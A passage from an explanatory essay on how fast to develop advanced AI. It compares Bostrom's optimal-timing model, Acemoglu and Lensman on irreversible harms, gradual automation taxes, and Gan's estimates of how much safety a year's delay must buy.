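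Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. The newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that risk can be "outrun". That overstates the conclusion, because according to a passage 2PM quotes from the paper, faster growth can raise transition risk and the safest rate may be finite.

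### People alive today and people not yet born

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent many later deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, should arrive if only people now alive count. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

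Waiting makes sense if the risk falls quickly enough. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth in a year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 percent. That relative gain of 2.5 percent only offsets the year's deaths, so a long wait is not worthwhile. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a 3 percent yearly discount on future life.

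| Yearly cut in risk | Risk starts at 20%, no discount | Risk starts at 20%, 3% discount | Risk starts at 50%, no discount | Risk starts at 50%, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
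| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Discounting favours delay here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that AI might add. If AI also made life much better, discounting could instead favour moving faster, because people would want the improvement sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many versions of his model the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause before widespread use. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause ranges from under four months to about four years across his eight scenarios, and is 1.3 years in half of them. The pause could be shorter if the system passed tests and longer if it failed them.

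Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries, or let chips and algorithms keep improving so that progress resumes in a dangerous jump. Supporters of a pause reply that most of the problems he lists are ways a pause could fail, and that governments already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian. A LessWrong critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* described its calculation as "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and expected people to cite it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a better one.

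The 97 percent limit also assumes that rejuvenation would come quickly. If it took decades of clinical trials, many people would die before benefiting, even if the launch were immediate.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that even a delay of centuries matters very little if it makes survival slightly more likely. On this view, if civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. The two papers' conclusions are consistent because they apply to different groups of people.

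### Learning about harms and adjusting to change

Less extreme harms can also justify going slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology while people are still learning what damage it does. As Jones notes, they find that delaying adoption can be best if some of the damage is irreversible.

Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 3 in its first year and a total of 60 in later years, but there is a 10 percent chance that using it causes permanent damage worth 200. If a year of study would reveal the danger, waiting is worth 54 on average (0.9 × 60), while adopting at once is worth 37. If people could undo the damage by switching the technology off after a year, adopting at once would be worth 57, which is better than waiting. If people could discover the danger only by using the technology, trying it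 at a tenth of full scale for a year would be worth about 52.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) cites Koh and Sanguanmoo's related result that a speed limit adapting to new evidence gives the best protection in the worst case.

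In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo argue for gradual automation even without a risk of catastrophe. Workers need time to leave the jobs that machines take over, so sudden automation cuts the incomes of many people who would have moved on if it had come gradually. They therefore recommend taxing automation temporarily. The best tax depends on how quickly workers can move and how much their losses matter compared with other people's gains. The tax would delay part of the growth from automation without giving it up permanently.

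### How much safety a year's delay must buy

To compare the main arguments, suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a government can delay it by one year. The table shows how much the delay must lower that risk to be worthwhile under each argument.

| What counts | Cost of the delay | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, if AI raises growth from 2 to 4 percent | 1.9 percent of income | 1.8 |
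| Income and lives, at $10 million a life | About $70,000 per person | 0.7 |
| Years left to people now alive, if AI raises them from 40 to 1,400 | 2.5 percent of people die before AI arrives | 2.2 |
| Humanity's survival, if all technology is delayed | Another year at a 0.1 percent risk | 0.1 |
| Everyone who could live in the next billion years | A billionth of the future | 0.0000001 |

A delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile by the second, fourth and fifth standards, but not by the first or third. If AI added only 20 years of life, the figure in the third row would drop from 2.2 to about 0.6. The last row is the most sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the required reduction in risk would rise to nearly 3 points if life before AI counted for little compared with life after it.

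A year's delay might not lower the risk by even one point. That depends on how much safety research achieves in the year, which Gan points out nobody has measured. His model uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the risk of losing control of AI at 75 percent if companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts. In one policy he studies, a company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the development research it had planned takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

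This policy cuts the risk to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. Part of the risk reduction therefore comes from taking computing power away from customers, and a year's delay without doing so would reduce the risk less.

Gan also asks whether a company could keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. The final model's monthly risk would start at about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, the company could not meet the ceiling with only a year's delay.
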